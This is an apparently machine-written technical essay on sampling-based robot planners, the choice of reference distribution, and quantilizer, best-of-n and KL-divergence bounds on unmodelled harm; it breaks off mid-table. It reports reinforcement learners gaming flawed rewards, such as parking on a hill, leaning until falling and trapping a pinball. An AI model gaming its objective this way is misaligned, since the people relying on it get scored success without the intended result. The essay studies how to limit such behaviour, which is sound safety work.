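# Gaussian noise and demonstration-derived priors as the reference distribution in sampling-based planning

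## How a sampling planner works and why its sampling distribution matters for safety

Sampling-based planners choose the next actions of a robot or software agent. They draw many candidate action sequences at random, predict the result of each, score the predictions and shift their choice toward the sequences that scored well. Roboticists favour these planners because they only need to try actions in a simulator, so they can cope with collisions and abrupt penalties that solvers based on derivatives can't handle. However, they need a lot of computation, since a single decision can take thousands of simulated attempts.

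A sampling planner draws random candidate plans from a probability distribution, which engineers usually choose for efficiency, so that many candidates fall near good solutions. Safety is another reason to examine this choice. AI safety researchers who study limited optimization have argued that an agent with an imperfect objective is safe only if it stays close to behaviour that was already safe, such as what a trusted person would do. A planner's sampling distribution seems a natural place to represent that behaviour. However, standard planners sample noise around their own latest plan, and it is far from obvious that such noise can be trusted.

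### The planning loop

A *world model* is a simulator, often a trained neural network, that predicts what follows from a sequence of actions. A *plan* is a sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps, the *horizon*. The *cost* of a plan is the number the planner is designed to minimize, and it is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. *LaLa-World* (2026), a paper on world models that accept actions described in ordinary language, illustrates planning with the example of moving a cup. People picture the outcomes of several movements and pick the one that brings the cup nearest to where they want it.

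The robot observes the scene, and the planner draws a batch of candidate plans. The world model predicts the outcome of each plan, the cost function scores the outcomes, and the planner settles on a plan. The robot executes only the first action, or the first few, before it observes and plans again. This is called *model predictive control*. Replanning helps correct for predictions that drift from reality, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports that, on simulated manipulation tasks with distant goals, the success rate was 23% without feedback from new observations and 30% with it. Predicting all the way to the goal raised success to 47%.

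The simplest planner, random shooting, draws one batch of plans and picks the one with the best score. Honda (2025) points out in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial and survey, that the number of samples random shooting needs grows exponentially with the number of action variables. Practical planners therefore also use the scores to decide where to sample, and two methods of doing this dominate.

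The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) selects and refits:

1. Draw a batch of plans from a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, with a mean and a spread for every action variable at every step.
2. Roll the plans out in the world model and compute their costs.
3. Keep the cheapest few, the *elites*, and discard the rest.
4. Set the mean and spread to those of the elites, and return to step 1 for a fixed number of rounds.

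In *Visuo-Tactile World Models*, Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues (2026) planned this way for a Franka robot arm with touch sensors in its fingertips. Each plan covered two seconds at six steps a second, with seven numbers per step, so the search ran over 84 numbers. It started from mean zero and standard deviation one, and in each of ten rounds it drew 36 plans and kept five. The robot then carried out in full the best-scoring plan from any round.

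*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) discards nothing and takes a weighted average:

1. Start from the *nominal plan*, the planner's current best, and add Gaussian noise to it many times over to make the candidates.
2. Roll the candidates out and compute their costs.
3. Give each candidate a weight that falls exponentially with its cost.
4. Take the weighted average as the new nominal plan, execute its first action, and shift the rest forward by one step as the start of the next round.

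For K candidates with costs S₁ to S_K, the weight of candidate k is

w_k = exp(−(S_k − S_min)/λ) / Σ_j exp(−(S_j − S_min)/λ).

Subtracting the smallest sampled cost, S_min, leaves the weights unchanged and only keeps the computer from rounding them all to zero. The parameter λ is the *temperature*. All the weight goes to the lowest-cost candidate as λ approaches zero, and the weights become nearly equal as λ grows. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Williams, Drews and colleagues, 2017), a standard source for the method, calls λ the "inverse temperature". Williams and colleagues used MPPI to drive a one-fifth-scale car round a dirt track for more than 100 kilometres. By their count, sampling 1,200 plans of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, takes about 4.8 million evaluations of the vehicle model every second.

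CEM uses only the ranking of the scores, so every elite sample gets the same weight, however narrowly it qualified. MPPI also uses the size of the cost differences, and the temperature determines how much a given difference matters.

### Harm that the cost leaves out

Suppose a robot arm has to press a button, and a thin glass stands directly between its hand and the button. The cost function includes only the distance left to the button and the effort of moving. Even if a perfect world model predicted that the glass would fall and break, the plan's cost would not change. The broken glass is an *unmodelled harm*, meaning damage that the cost function does not measure.

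The example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which a robot that earns reward only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its way. The paper's general argument is that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else, so an optimizer may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses a toy version as a test environment, in which a vase sits on the shortest path across a grid and the agent should take the longer way round.

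Adding a term for the glass to the cost function works if somebody foresaw the harm, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges, but it doesn't address harms that nobody foresaw. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) observes that side effects often don't prevent the agent from finishing its task, and that designers typically find it hard to identify them in advance. For example, a robot that scratches the wall can still deliver the box, so the scratch doesn't affect its success rate.

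Image-based costs detect a little more. Higuera and colleagues score a plan by the distance between the network's encodings of the predicted final image and a goal image. A glass left on its side would presumably increase that distance, but a hairline crack or damage outside the camera's view would add almost nothing. The world model may also lack a separate collision test. In *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026) note that theirs has none and represents obstacles only implicitly, by predicting no motion into them. That may be enough for a wall, but a glass moves when something hits it, so the model may still predict motion into the glass.

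Made-up numbers show what MPPI does with the arm. Take three candidates, with costs in arbitrary units. The weights follow from the formula above.

| Candidate | Sideways swing | Cost | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the glass | 0 cm | 2 | 0.705 | 0.982 |
| Around it | 20 cm | 3 | 0.259 | 0.018 |
| Far around it | 40 cm | 5 | 0.035 | 0.000006 |

At λ = 1 the averaged plan swings out by 6.6 cm, and at λ = 0.25 by 0.4 cm. If the hand needs 6 cm to clear the glass, it clears it at λ = 1 and breaks it at λ = 0.25. It clears the glass only by chance, because the calculation doesn't take the glass into account. If the hand needed 8 cm, both averaged plans would hit the glass, even though two of the three candidates are harmless.

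More search has a similar effect to a lower temperature. If only one plan in a thousand goes through the glass, but such plans always score best, a robot that executes one random draw breaks the glass 0.1% of the time. Random shooting with 36 candidates breaks it 3.5% of the time, since one harmful candidate in the batch is enough. With 9,000 independent candidates, the figure exceeds 99.9%. This number of candidates is realistic, as *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives both CEM and MPPI 9,000 simulated rollouts per decision. A distribution that is nearly harmless to sample from once can therefore be dangerous when a planner optimizes over many samples.

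### Measuring how far a planner has moved

To limit this effect, we have to measure it. Plans consist of continuous numbers, so the probability of sampling any exact plan is zero. We therefore use *probability density*, the probability per unit of volume around a plan. Integrating the density over a region of plans gives the probability of sampling a plan in that region.

The *density ratio* of two distributions at a plan is the plan's density under one divided by its density under the other. Dividing the density under the planner's new distribution by the density under the *reference distribution*, the one from which departures are measured or penalized, gives how many times more likely the planner has made that plan. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average logarithm of this ratio over plans drawn from the new distribution: KL(F‖H) = E_F[log(f(V)/h(V))], where F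 is the new distribution, H is the reference, and f and h are their densities over plans V. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and swapping them generally changes its value.

Before weighting, each of the three candidates in the table has probability 1/3. At λ = 1, weighting makes the plan through the glass 2.1 times as likely, and the KL divergence from equal weights is 0.38 nats. At λ = 0.25, weighting makes that plan 2.9 times as likely, and the divergence is 1.01 nats.

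The two measures can differ greatly for rare events. Suppose a class of harmful plans has probability 0.001 under the reference distribution and 0.05 after optimization, with all other plans scaled down in proportion. The harmful plans are now 50 times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only 0.15, less than half the value at λ = 1 in the table. It stays small because it is an average, and the harmful plans are still a small part of that average. A *density-ratio bound*, which guarantees that no plan becomes more than C times as likely as under the reference distribution, rules out such a jump for any C below 50. Quantilizers, agents that draw at random from the best fraction of a reference distribution, get their safety guarantee from a bound of this kind, whereas MPPI's theory is based on a KL penalty.

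Either way, the protection depends on how safe the reference distribution is. A tiny risk multiplied by a modest C is still small, but if the reference distribution breaks the glass half the time, staying close to it doesn't protect against that.

### Shape and source

For safety, the source of a distribution's parameters matters more than its shape. Planning papers, however, call almost any distribution that goes into a planner a "prior" and tend to describe it by its shape, such as Gaussian, mixture or diffusion model.

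Planners that sample from a Gaussian differ in where its mean and spread come from. In MPPI as Honda presents it, the mean is the planner's previous solution and an engineer sets the spread, so the distribution describes small random departures from that solution. In the search by Higuera and colleagues, the starting Gaussian has mean zero and unit spread, and so carries no information about anyone's behaviour. Mohan, Huang and Potamias (2026), in *DexLatentWorld*, also start CEM from a Gaussian, but they fit it to data. They take recordings of people handling objects with two hands and transfer the motions to eight robot hands. A network then compresses each short movement into 32 numbers, called a *latent action*. The starting Gaussian uses the mean and spread of those numbers across the training data. This initialization differs from that of Higuera and colleagues by only two lines of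 code, but it carries information about how people handle objects.

A sampling distribution fitted to data reflects how those data were produced. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta's FAIR laboratory and three academic institutions, sets the range of its high-level search from statistics of the actions in its training set. For the robot arm, those statistics summarize purposeful behaviour, from about 130 hours of recorded manipulation by real robots. For the maze experiments, they summarize noise, because the training episodes consist of randomly sampled actions. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) instead draws its candidates from a simple model of how a wheeled vehicle can move. This keeps plans physically possible, but a physically possible plan can still drive the vehicle into a person.

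The distribution's shape still matters somewhat. Mohan and colleagues fit a *diagonal* Gaussian, which treats every coordinate as independent of the others, so its samples can combine the start of one movement with the end of another in ways that no person in the recordings ever did. Using human data gives a reason to hope that the samples are harmless, but this kind of fit can weaken that reason.

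The choice of sampling distribution already affects real robots, though mostly in laboratories so far. Many recent systems plan with *latent world models*, which predict a compressed code of the scene instead of its pixels. Gao and colleagues describe CEM and MPPI as the typical planners for visual models of this kind. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, a robot arm using CEM at both levels of its planner picked up and placed a cup in 70% of trials. Gao and colleagues argue for replacing CEM and MPPI with tree search, which solved 29 of 30 block-pushing problems on a real robot, compared with 23 for CEM and MPPI. Their tree search still draws its actions from a prior that came with the world model, so the source of the sampled actions would still matter after a change of algorithm.

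A sampling distribution could make strong optimization safe only under two conditions. The behaviour it is based on must seldom cause harms that the cost function does not penalize, and the planner must stay near the distribution throughout its search, not just at the start. Mohan and colleagues' Gaussian has a human source, but after the first round CEM replaces it with a distribution fitted to the lowest-cost samples.

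## What the quantilizer guarantee requires of its reference distribution

A planner that always takes the lowest-cost plan will break the glass whenever doing so lowers the cost even slightly. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a milder rule that limits how often this can happen. Her *q-quantilizer* ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected score and draws one at random from the best fraction q. For a planner, each action is a whole plan. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a reference distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them.

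The fraction q sets the strength of the optimization. At q = 1 the agent imitates the reference distribution, and as q approaches zero it picks the best plan that has any probability under the reference. Suppose a careful person breaks the glass in one of every 1,000 reaches, and the planner's objective ranks those reaches above all others. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top-ranked 100 of every 1,000 reaches, so it breaks the glass 1% of the time. At q = 0.01 it breaks the glass 10% of the time, and at q = 0.001 it does so every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes such a setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while the risk rises, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly.

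### The bound and its proof

Let h be the density of the reference distribution H over plans V, and f the density of the quantilizer's choices, F. Sort the plans by cost and find the threshold at which the cheapest ones add up to probability q. For plans cheaper than the threshold, the quantilizer keeps the reference's proportions and divides by q so that the total comes to one, which makes f(V) = h(V)/q. For plans dearer than the threshold, f(V) = 0. Plans exactly at the threshold share whatever probability is left over, and no plan's share exceeds h(V)/q. So for every plan

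f(V) ≤ h(V)/q.

Now let d(V) be the unmodelled harm that plan V does, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by d(V) and adding up over all plans gives

E_F[d(V)] ≤ E_H[d(V)]/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of its reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The second step is valid only if harm is non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.

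The proof works for any ranking of plans, even an inaccurate one. If the world model mispredicts half the outcomes, the quantilizer will pick worse plans, but no plan will be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. This matters for learned world models because a strong search tends to find the plans whose outcomes the model predicts too favourably.

A quantilizer needs a rule for actions tied at the threshold. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, follows Taylor in ordering tied actions arbitrarily, whereas *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) splits the remaining probability among them in proportion to the reference. Proportional splitting can be much safer. If 40% of the reference plans press the button and all tie for the lowest cost, a 0.1-quantilizer with proportional splitting draws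 from the whole 40%, and no plan becomes more than 2.5 times as likely as under the reference. Arbitrary ordering could select a quarter of those plans and make each ten times as likely.

### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that, among all strategies whose expected harm is at most C times the reference's for every non-negative harm function, the quantilizer with q = 1/C has the lowest expected cost.

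In this argument, an adversary chooses which plans are harmful. If a strategy makes one plan t times as likely as it was under the reference, the adversary can put all the harm in that plan, which makes expected harm t times as large. To keep expected harm within C times its reference value, the strategy must therefore keep each plan's probability within C times its reference probability. The strategy with the lowest expected cost under that cap is a quantilizer, which raises the lowest-cost plans to the cap, then the next lowest, until the probabilities sum to one.

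This optimality depends on the designer knowing little about the harm. A commenter in the online discussion *explained simply quantilizers* describes the right situation for a quantilizer as one where a safe policy is easy to specify, but the only thing easy to specify about the harm is that it is never negative. A designer who knows more can do better. For example, if only plans that pass within 6 cm of the glass can do harm, the designer can forbid those plans and let the planner optimize over the rest without restriction.

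The guarantee fails if the planner can choose a plan that the reference never produces. As Carey notes, the demonstrations give no information about how harmful such a plan is, so the possible loss has no limit. When plans consist of continuous numbers, any method that settles on one fixed plan has the same problem, because every exact plan has probability zero under the reference. For example, an engineer might add a penalty to the planner's objective for plans unlike the demonstrations, then execute the plan with the lowest total. This would usually keep the plan close to human behaviour, but it gives no worst-case bound, since all the harm could lie in that plan.

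### When quantilization is the right choice

Carey considers the case where the part of performance that the designer left out can be good as well as bad. In his framework, true performance is the sum of an explicit reward U, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward I, which it can't. (Reward is the negative of cost.) Carey assumes that the demonstrations are *k-adequate*, meaning that their average implicit reward is at least −k. A teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions, but must then show it in the demonstrations.

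Carey compared the performance each strategy can guarantee. In the table, D is the distribution of demonstrated actions, Q is the quantilizer's distribution, and c is a positive number.

| Implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, no lower limit | Quantilization | E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| At least −c, no upper limit | Optimization or imitation | max U − c, or E_D[U] − k |
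| No limit either way | Imitation | E_D[U] − k |

Taylor's original setting is the first row with c = 0. Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can mask hidden harm in the demonstrations' average. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer can lose up to 10 units when no action has a hidden benefit, and up to 28 when hidden benefits can reach 2. This could happen with a robot arm if its demonstrators often moved glasses away from the edge of the table. The cost function wouldn't count this benefit, so a quantilizer might stop moving the glasses but still reproduce the demonstrators' occasional breakages.

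Even in the first row, a small q is worth using only if it raises the explicit reward enough to offset the added risk of hidden loss. With k = 1 and c = 0, imitation risks one unit of hidden loss and a 0.1-quantilizer risks ten. The quantilizer therefore offers the better guarantee only if selecting the top tenth raises expected explicit reward by more than nine units; otherwise, the designer should use imitation.

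Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed rewards. Mountain Car rewarded being far to the right, so a conventional reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. Hopper, where a simulated robot has to move forward, rewarded leaning, so the learner leaned until it fell over. In video pinball, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept bouncing and scoring points indefinitely. To make the quantilizers, Carey trained networks to imitate only the best-scoring fraction of recorded human play, from 901 recordings for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for video pinball.

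The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the 0.01-quantilizer did clearly better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and pinball. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, because the implicit reward could be positive in the other two games. Carey identifies two gaps between theory and practice. The agents had only samples from the demonstration distribution, and the networks only approximated the quantilizer. The first gap is large when q is small, because few recordings remain. The top 1% of 3,835 recordings is about 38, and the top 1% of 380 is about four.

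### The bound for exponential weights

MPPI weights plans exponentially and has no cut-off, but a similar bound holds. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, state the standard result for language models: if an agent maximizes expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference, the best distribution is the reference reweighted by the exponential of the reward. With cost in place of reward, and the temperature λ as the size of the penalty, the density becomes

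f(V) = h(V) exp(−(S(V) − S_min)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(−(S − S_min)/λ) over the reference distribution. S_min is now the lowest cost of any plan in the reference's support, and not just the lowest in one batch of samples. Since no plan costs less than S_min, the exponential is never greater than one. Hence

f(V) ≤ h(V)/Z,

and the second step of the quantilizer proof goes through with Z in place of q.

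Suppose that 1% of the reference plans cost 0, the other 99% cost 5, and λ = 1. Then Z = 0.01 + 0.99 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0167, and 1/Z is about 60. If a harm has a probability of one in a million under the reference, the planner can raise that probability to at most about 6 in 100,000. Raising λ to 2.5 lowers the factor to about 7, while lowering λ toward zero raises it toward 100, which is the factor for a quantilizer that keeps the best 1%.

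A designer can fix q in advance, but Z depends on the task, specifically on how rare low-cost plans are. This can make the bound useless for long plans. The touch-sensing robot arm, for example, searched over plans of 84 numbers. If the reference is a standard Gaussian in each number, the cost is half the sum of the squared numbers, and λ = 1, then each number contributes a factor of 1/√2 to Z, so 1/Z is 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion. A harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference could then become certain without violating the bound, though the actual harm may be much smaller.

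The calculation also assumes that the planner draws one plan at random from the reweighted distribution. Standard MPPI instead executes a weighted average of plans, which may be a plan that the reference almost never produces. For example, if half the plans pass to the left of the glass and half to the right, their average goes through it.

### Executing one of N draws

A planner can bound its probability of harm without computing Z. Suppose it draws N plans independently from the reference and executes one of them unchanged. It can do harm only if at least one of the N plans is harmful. If each draw is harmful with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than Np. The planner is therefore at most N times as likely to do harm as if it executed a single draw. This holds for any rule for choosing among the draws, even one that picks a harmful plan whenever one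 is drawn.

When one in a thousand plans from the reference distribution was harmful, random shooting with 36 candidates broke the glass 3.5% of the time, just under the bound of 3.6%. If only one plan in a million is harmful, the probability of harm stays below 0.9% even with 9,000 candidates.

Beirami and colleagues derive the exact output distribution of the usual rule, *best-of-n*, which executes the highest-scoring of n draws. If a fraction F of the reference scores no better than a given output, and a fraction F⁻ scores strictly worse, best-of-n produces that output with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. This is at most n times the output's reference probability, F − F⁻. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same factor by bounding the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence. As the order goes to infinity, the divergence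 becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio, and the bound tends to log n.

Best-of-n is easier to build than a quantilizer, and the commenters in *explained simply quantilizers* regard it as almost as good. A 0.1-quantilizer and best-of-10 can each make a plan at most ten times as likely as it is under the reference. When costs have no ties, the quantilizer's choice averages the 5th percentile of cost under the reference, while best-of-10 averages about the 9th because it reaches the full factor of ten only for the very lowest-cost plans.

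A planner could also pick one of its N draws at random, using MPPI's weights as the probabilities. Its factor is then at most (1 − (1 − Z)^N)/Z, which never exceeds N or 1/Z. The worst case occurs when each competing draw has an unnormalized weight of zero or one, and the formula averages over how many have weight one. In the example with Z ≈ 0.0167, drawing 36 plans gives a factor of at most about 27, compared with 60 for the full reweighted distribution. A small sample therefore limits optimization as well as computation. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) also proves that, with finitely many draws, this selection rule always stays closer to the reference in KL divergence than full reweighting does.

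### A limit on KL divergence is weaker

Engineers often limit or penalize KL divergence instead of the largest density ratio. Limiting the ratio to C also limits the divergence to log C, because the divergence is an average of the log ratio, but limiting the divergence doesn't limit the largest ratio.

Suppose harmful plans have probability μ under the reference, and a planner raises this to p. The smallest KL divergence at which it can do so is

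p log(p/μ) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − μ)),

which it reaches by scaling all the harmful plans up by one factor and all the others down by another. With μ at one in a million, a limit of 5 nats allows p to reach about 41%. A ratio limit of e⁵, or about 148, allows only 0.015%. Both limits come to 5 on the logarithmic scale, but the KL limit allows harmful plans to become about 411,000 times as likely.

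Exponential reweighting produces this worst case if all harmless plans have the same cost and all harmful plans have a cost about 13.5λ lower. The factor 1/Z is then also about 411,000, so an engineer could see the danger from the 1/Z bound but not from the KL figure of 5.

Making the reference safer helps much less under a KL limit than under a ratio limit. If the reference probability of harm falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the maximum probability of harm under the ratio limit also falls by a factor of a thousand. Under the 5-nat KL limit, it falls only from 41% to 27%, because it depends on the logarithm of the reference probability.

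Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare the same two limits for a different harm, a generative model reproducing a copyrighted work. Their reference is a "safe" model trained without access to that work. If the log ratio between the two models never exceeds k bits, any event is at most 2^k times as likely under the generative model as under the safe one. For a KL limit, they also had to assume that the log ratio stays within a fraction ε of its average, except with probability δ. The bound is then 2^((1+ε)k) times the safe model's probability, plus δ. The assumption about the average fails badly in the 41% example, where the log ratio averages 5 but is about 12.9 for harmful plans and −0.5 for the rest.

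It therefore helps to know how a planner produced its KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. For 148 draws, this bound is about 4 nats. An engineer who knew only the bound would have to allow for the probability of a harm rising from one in a million to 34%. If the engineer also knew that the planner had executed one of 148 draws, the limit would be 0.015%.

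### The reference's own harm

Each of these ratio bounds multiplies the expected harm of the reference distribution by a factor. An engineer can often calculate the factor, which may come from q, Z or N, but the reference's expected harm has to be established separately. If it is unknown, the bound doesn't limit harm to any known level, so it isn't a safety guarantee. MIRI likewise cautions that quantilization depends strongly on how the designer specifies the distribution, and that it behaves poorly in repeated games.

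Vyas and colleagues give a case where the reference fails to make copying unlikely, even though the ratio bound still holds. If a user's prompt contains the copyrighted text and asks the model to print it, the safe model will print it too. They accept this result because a model with no access to the work would have done the same. The owner of a robot arm would be less willing to accept broken glasses because the reference also broke them.

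The quantilizer guarantee bounds expected harm, so the severity of a harmful plan matters as well as its frequency. *Embedded Agency* describes the appeal of trusting a class of actions without having to trust each one. The reference distribution may contain some terrible plans, as long as they are rare enough for their severity. A plan with a one-in-a-million probability that does a million units of damage adds one unit of expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer could raise that to 100 units.

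Rare harms take many trials to measure, because an event with probability μ occurs on average once in 1/μ ordinary trials (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). Even if 3,835 independent demonstrations, as many as Carey had for Hopper, were all harmless, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.08% at the 95% confidence level. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise that to 8%. Lowering the upper limit for the reference to one in a million would take about three million harmless demonstrations.

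Yang and colleagues reduce the sampling needed to estimate how often a language model produces a rare event. They alter the model's weights so that the event happens more often, then correct the estimate for the change. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. However, their method needs a test that recognizes the event, and nobody can write one for a harm that nobody foresaw. Unforeseen harms are a large part of the reason for wanting a reference distribution. For these harms, the evidence that the reference distribution is safe has to come from the track record of the people or systems whose behaviour it describes, and a model trained to imitate them may not share that record.

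## Reference, proposal and starting point: three roles a distribution can play in a planner

Every bound in the previous section compares the planner with one distribution, the reference. When a planning paper uses the word "prior" loosely, it can be unclear which distribution is the reference. Honda writes that the prior defines the region from which a planner draws its candidates and penalizes departures from itself, and he compares it to the initial guess of an iterative solver. These are three separate roles, and different distributions can fill them.

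The planner is penalized for departing from the reference distribution, and it draws candidate plans from the *proposal distribution*. A *starting distribution* only sets where a search begins, and the search may then move anywhere. Data from careful people can supply any of these distributions, but only a reference distribution can limit how much more likely a harmful plan becomes.

### From free energy to the averaging rule

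Williams and colleagues derive MPPI from a limit on what any planner can achieve. Let H be the reference distribution with density h, and let F be any distribution that the planner might adopt instead, with density f. An average under H equals an average under F in which each plan counts h/f times:

E_H[exp(−S(V)/λ)] = E_F[exp(−S(V)/λ) · h(V)/f(V)].

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Taking logarithms and multiplying by −λ, which reverses the inequality, gives

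−λ log E_H[exp(−S(V)/λ)] ≤ E_F[S(V)] + λ KL(F‖H).

The right-hand side is the expected cost plus λ times the KL divergence from the reference. The left-hand side doesn't depend on F, so no distribution can bring the total below it. Williams and colleagues call the logarithm on the left the *free energy*. Multiplied by −λ, it behaves like a soft minimum of the cost. For three equally likely plans with costs 2, 3 and 5, like the three routes past the glass, this soft minimum is 2.75 at λ = 1 and 2.27 at λ = 0.25. The average cost is 3.33 and the true minimum is 2.

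The two sides are equal when the quantity inside the F-average is the same for every plan. This happens only when F is F*, the reweighted reference from the previous section, to which the 1/Z bound applies. F* has density f*(V) ∝ h(V) exp(−S(V)/λ). For the three plans at λ = 1, F* has an expected cost of 2.365 and a KL penalty of 0.385, which add up to the 2.75 on the left side.

So far, H could be almost any distribution, including one fitted to human behavior. Williams and colleagues choose Gaussian noise around a fixed plan, usually one with zero control input. If F is a Gaussian with the same covariance, the KL penalty is half the squared distance between the means, measured in units of the noise. When the reference mean is zero, this penalty is an ordinary penalty on control effort.

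A planner can't draw from F* directly, because it can compute a plan's cost only by simulating the plan. Williams and colleagues therefore look for the Gaussian closest to F*. They hold its spread fixed and choose the mean that minimizes KL(F*‖Gaussian). The mean affects this divergence only through its average squared distance to plans drawn from F*, which is smallest when the mean is the average of those plans, so the new nominal plan is E_F*[V]. They could also have minimized KL(Gaussian‖F*), but that problem isn't convex, and they wanted to avoid tuning gradient steps in a real-time controller.

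### What the importance weight corrects

The planner still has to estimate an average under F* from plans drawn somewhere else. Let G be the proposal distribution, with density g. Then E_F*[V] = E_G[w(V)V], where the *importance weight* w is

w(V) = f*(V)/g(V) ∝ exp(−S(V)/λ) × h(V)/g(V).

The first factor depends only on the cost. The second is the density of the reference divided by that of the proposal, which corrects for sampling from the proposal instead of the reference. If the proposal produces some plan three times as often as the reference would, this factor multiplies the weight of each copy by one third.

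A made-up example shows what happens without the second factor. Each plan is a single number v, the distance in centimetres that the hand swings sideways on its way to the button. Careful people swing 20 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and this Gaussian is the reference. The cost is v²/50, which is lowest for the straight path, and λ is 1. The hand must swing at least 6 cm to clear the glass. Each proposal is also a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 cm.

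| Centre of the proposal | Average plan, full weights | Average plan, cost factor only | Effective draws out of 1,200, full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm (the reference) | 10 cm | 10 cm | 72 |
| 10 cm | 10 cm | 5 cm | 1,039 |
| 0 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm | 72 |

With full weights, the answer is 10 cm whichever proposal the planner samples from. With the cost factor alone, the planner implicitly treats the proposal as the reference, so the answer depends on the proposal, and two of the three proposals lead to a broken glass. The answers in those two cases would be correct if people swung 10 cm or 0 cm on average.

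The last column measures sampling error. *ProxPI* (Im, Lim and Lee, 2026) equates K draws with K/(1 + χ²) equally weighted ones, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the target F* and the proposal. The middle row uses its draws best because its proposal is already centered on the answer, which is why planners often sample around their current plan. In the same row, however, leaving out the second factor changes a safe answer into one that collides.

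Full weights remove the proposal's influence only when there are enough draws. With a single draw, the normalized weight is always one, so the planner executes a plan straight from the proposal. In the bottom row, that plan hits the glass 88% of the time. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) cites a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with KL(F*‖G). The touch-sensing arm's plans each contain 84 numbers. If the target has the same spread as the proposal but is shifted by half a standard deviation in each number, the divergence is 10.5 nats, and e^10.5 is about 36,000.

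Drawing more samples doesn't help if the proposal never produces some of the plans that are possible under the target. *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration* (2026) states that the proposal's support must contain the target's. Even then, the weights can have infinite variance if the proposal's density is much lower than the target's in some regions.

### Planners that sample from their own reference

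Many current versions of MPPI omit the second factor, and the algebra is still correct. Honda's prior, the Gaussian around the previous solution, is also the distribution he samples from. Im and colleagues state explicitly that their base distribution equals the sampling distribution, so the two densities cancel and only the cost remains in the weights. *MOSAIC* (2026), a paper on controlling robot diffusion models, and *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) both describe MPPI with the same cost-only weights and a Gaussian that the planner re-centres after every round. In all four, the only penalty besides the task cost is for departing from the planner's own latest plan.

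*Soft MPCritic* (Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah, 2026) keeps the older arrangement. It samples candidates by adding noise to the current plan but leaves the reference at zero, and every weight includes a term that corrects for the difference. In code, this correction is one extra sum per candidate. Williams and colleagues use a parameter α that can place the reference anywhere between zero and the current plan.

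A planner can also correct only partly for the difference between its proposal and its reference. *Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral Strategies* (Asmar, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) refines the proposal over several rounds before each action, changing both its mean and its spread. The printed algorithm includes a term for the shifted mean but none for the changed spread. If the intended reference is centered at zero and refinement halves the proposal's standard deviation, the weights correspond to a reference that is half as wide as intended and centered three-quarters of the way from zero to the refined plan.

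### Starting distributions, and a test for papers

A starting distribution sets the first mean, and sometimes the first spread, and is not used again. In the swing example, with careful people's 20 cm as the starting point, cost-only weights and a re-centred Gaussian, the mean moves to 10 cm after one round and 5 cm after two, so the second round already breaks the glass. Im and colleagues prove more generally that, for locally quadratic costs, the distance to the planner's final answer shrinks geometrically and the final answer is the same from any start. The Gaussian that Mohan and colleagues fitted to human hand movements is a starting distribution in this sense.

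A prior's role in any paper is easiest to identify from the loop that computes the weights, rather than from the derivation. If the prior's density multiplies the weights, or a matching penalty appears in the cost, the prior is a reference. If the planner draws candidates from the prior at every iteration, the prior is a proposal when the weights divide by its density, and also a reference when they do not. If the prior appears only before the loop begins, it is a starting point.

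| What the algorithm does with the prior | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the weights by its density | Reference | Noise around zero, in Banker and colleagues |
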